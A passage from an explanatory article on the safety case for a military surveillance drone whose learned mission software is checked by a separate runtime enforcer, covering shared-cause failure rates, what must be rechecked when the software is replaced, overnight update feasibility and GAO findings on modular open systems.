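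The shared causes make the rate about eleven times higher, and even a much better enforcer hardly lowers it. A fleet of 150 aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year would have roughly five such events a year instead of one every two years, though not all of them would cause a crash.

Engineers cannot easily show by testing that the shared fraction is small. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 0.1 per cent, they would have to observe about 3,000 dangerous commands with no shared failure. At one dangerous command per 100 flight hours, that takes 300,000 flight hours. They therefore have to base their argument mainly on the design, in which the enforcer has its own sensors, maps and power supply, and preferably a different supplier.

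### Replacing the mission software

If the owner of the surveillance drone replaces its mission software with a learned program from another supplier, much of the safety case stays valid. The enforcer's code has not changed, so the proofs and tests that compare it with its specification still apply. The evidence about the airframe, sensors and flight autonomy also still applies within the conditions engineers have tested. The evidence of isolation remains valid if the integrator keeps the same partitions and schedule.

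But the new program can break the assumptions behind this evidence:

| To recheck | Possible change | Would an interface test find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Message timing | Orders depend on images half a second old, not a tenth | Only if the interface limits the age of the data |
| Command rate | 40 orders a second, not one | Only if the interface limits the rate |
| Manoeuvres | Banks of up to 60 degrees, not 30 | Not if the interface permits both |
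| Operating area | Hills outside the terrain data that engineers checked | No |
| Human procedures | The program acts unless the operator objects, where the old one waited for approval | No |

If the enforcer needs 30 milliseconds to check an order, it can check about 33 a second. If 40 arrive each second and the enforcer checks them in turn, the queue grows, and after ten seconds a new order waits about two seconds for its check. A conformance test that sends one order at a time would not reveal this delay.

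The steeper turns lengthen the backup manoeuvre. If the drone rolls level at 20 degrees per second before it climbs, levelling takes 1.5 seconds from a 30-degree bank and 3 seconds from a 60-degree bank. At 100 metres per second, the drone flies another 150 metres towards the hill in the extra 1.5 seconds. A monitor that simulates the recovery from the actual bank angle accounts for this distance, but one with a fixed trigger distance does not.

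Replacing the program can change even the enforcer's failure rate, although the enforcer itself stays the same. Suppose the enforcer misses one in 10,000 dangerous altitude orders and one in 100 orders that would breach the geofence. If 9 per cent of the old program's dangerous orders concerned the geofence and the rest concerned altitude, the enforcer missed about one in 1,000 overall. If the geofence share is 50 per cent for the new program, it misses about one in 200. The owner therefore has to measure how often the new program issues each kind of dangerous order.

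(The US Navy's accidents in 2025 tests of uncrewed boats may also have involved integration problems, but without an established cause they are not good evidence for or against any of this.)

Engineers can shorten the list by enforcing the assumptions at runtime. The input manager could discard orders beyond 20 a second, and the flight autonomy could refuse banks above 30 degrees. A new program that exceeded these limits might then perform badly, but it would not invalidate the safety case. But the owner may have bought the program because it turns more sharply, and if the bank limit were raised, engineers would have to revisit that part of the safety argument.

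### Can an update take one night?

The Air Force hopes to integrate new mission software within hours, and an owner could do some of the rechecking that fast. Tools can compare contracts within minutes, and 1,000 processors that each simulate flight at ten times real speed would cover 80,000 flight hours in an eight-hour night. At a rate of one dangerous order per 100 flight hours, the simulation would produce about 800 dangerous orders, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7 per cent. Simulating the 300,000 flight hours needed to check for shared causes would take 30 hours, and the simulation would still not reveal any mistake in its own terrain map.

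An overnight update is therefore realistic for a retrained version of a familiar program that stays within limits the enforcer already imposes. A new supplier's first program needs longer if it brings new manoeuvres, a new operating area or new duties for the operators, because these require flight tests, surveys and training. The X-62A team changed its software between flights, but it had a safety pilot on board.

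### What the auditors found

Rapid replacement also depends on decisions made years earlier about which interfaces, models and data rights a programme will pay for. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed this planning in *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (January 2025) and found that 14 of 20 programmes reported using a modular open systems approach to at least some extent. Others cited barriers such as the cost and time of the extra design work. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says DOD Must Improve Modular Open Systems Use in Weapons Development*, none of the 20 had formally analysed the costs and benefits, so nobody had established whether savings on later upgrades would outweigh the cost of the extra design work.

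GAO also found that the Defense Department did not consistently coordinate these design decisions across programmes, and may have missed chances to save money by sharing parts. GAO's summary of the review, *DoD Needs Better Planning to Attain Benefits of Modular Open Systems*, adds that departmental policy did not explain how the modular requirements apply to programmes that aim to build prototypes or field equipment within five years. These programmes are the most likely to want rapid software changes.

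GAO's review covered cost and planning rather than safety, but the gaps it found would also affect a safety case. A programme that has not estimated the cost of upgrades has probably not budgeted for rechecking the enforcer after each one. In a separate assessment, GAO found that most programmes reported using a modular approach but few planned to use a digital twin, a virtual copy of the product. Without an accurate simulation of the vehicle, the owner would have to do much more of the rechecking in flight.
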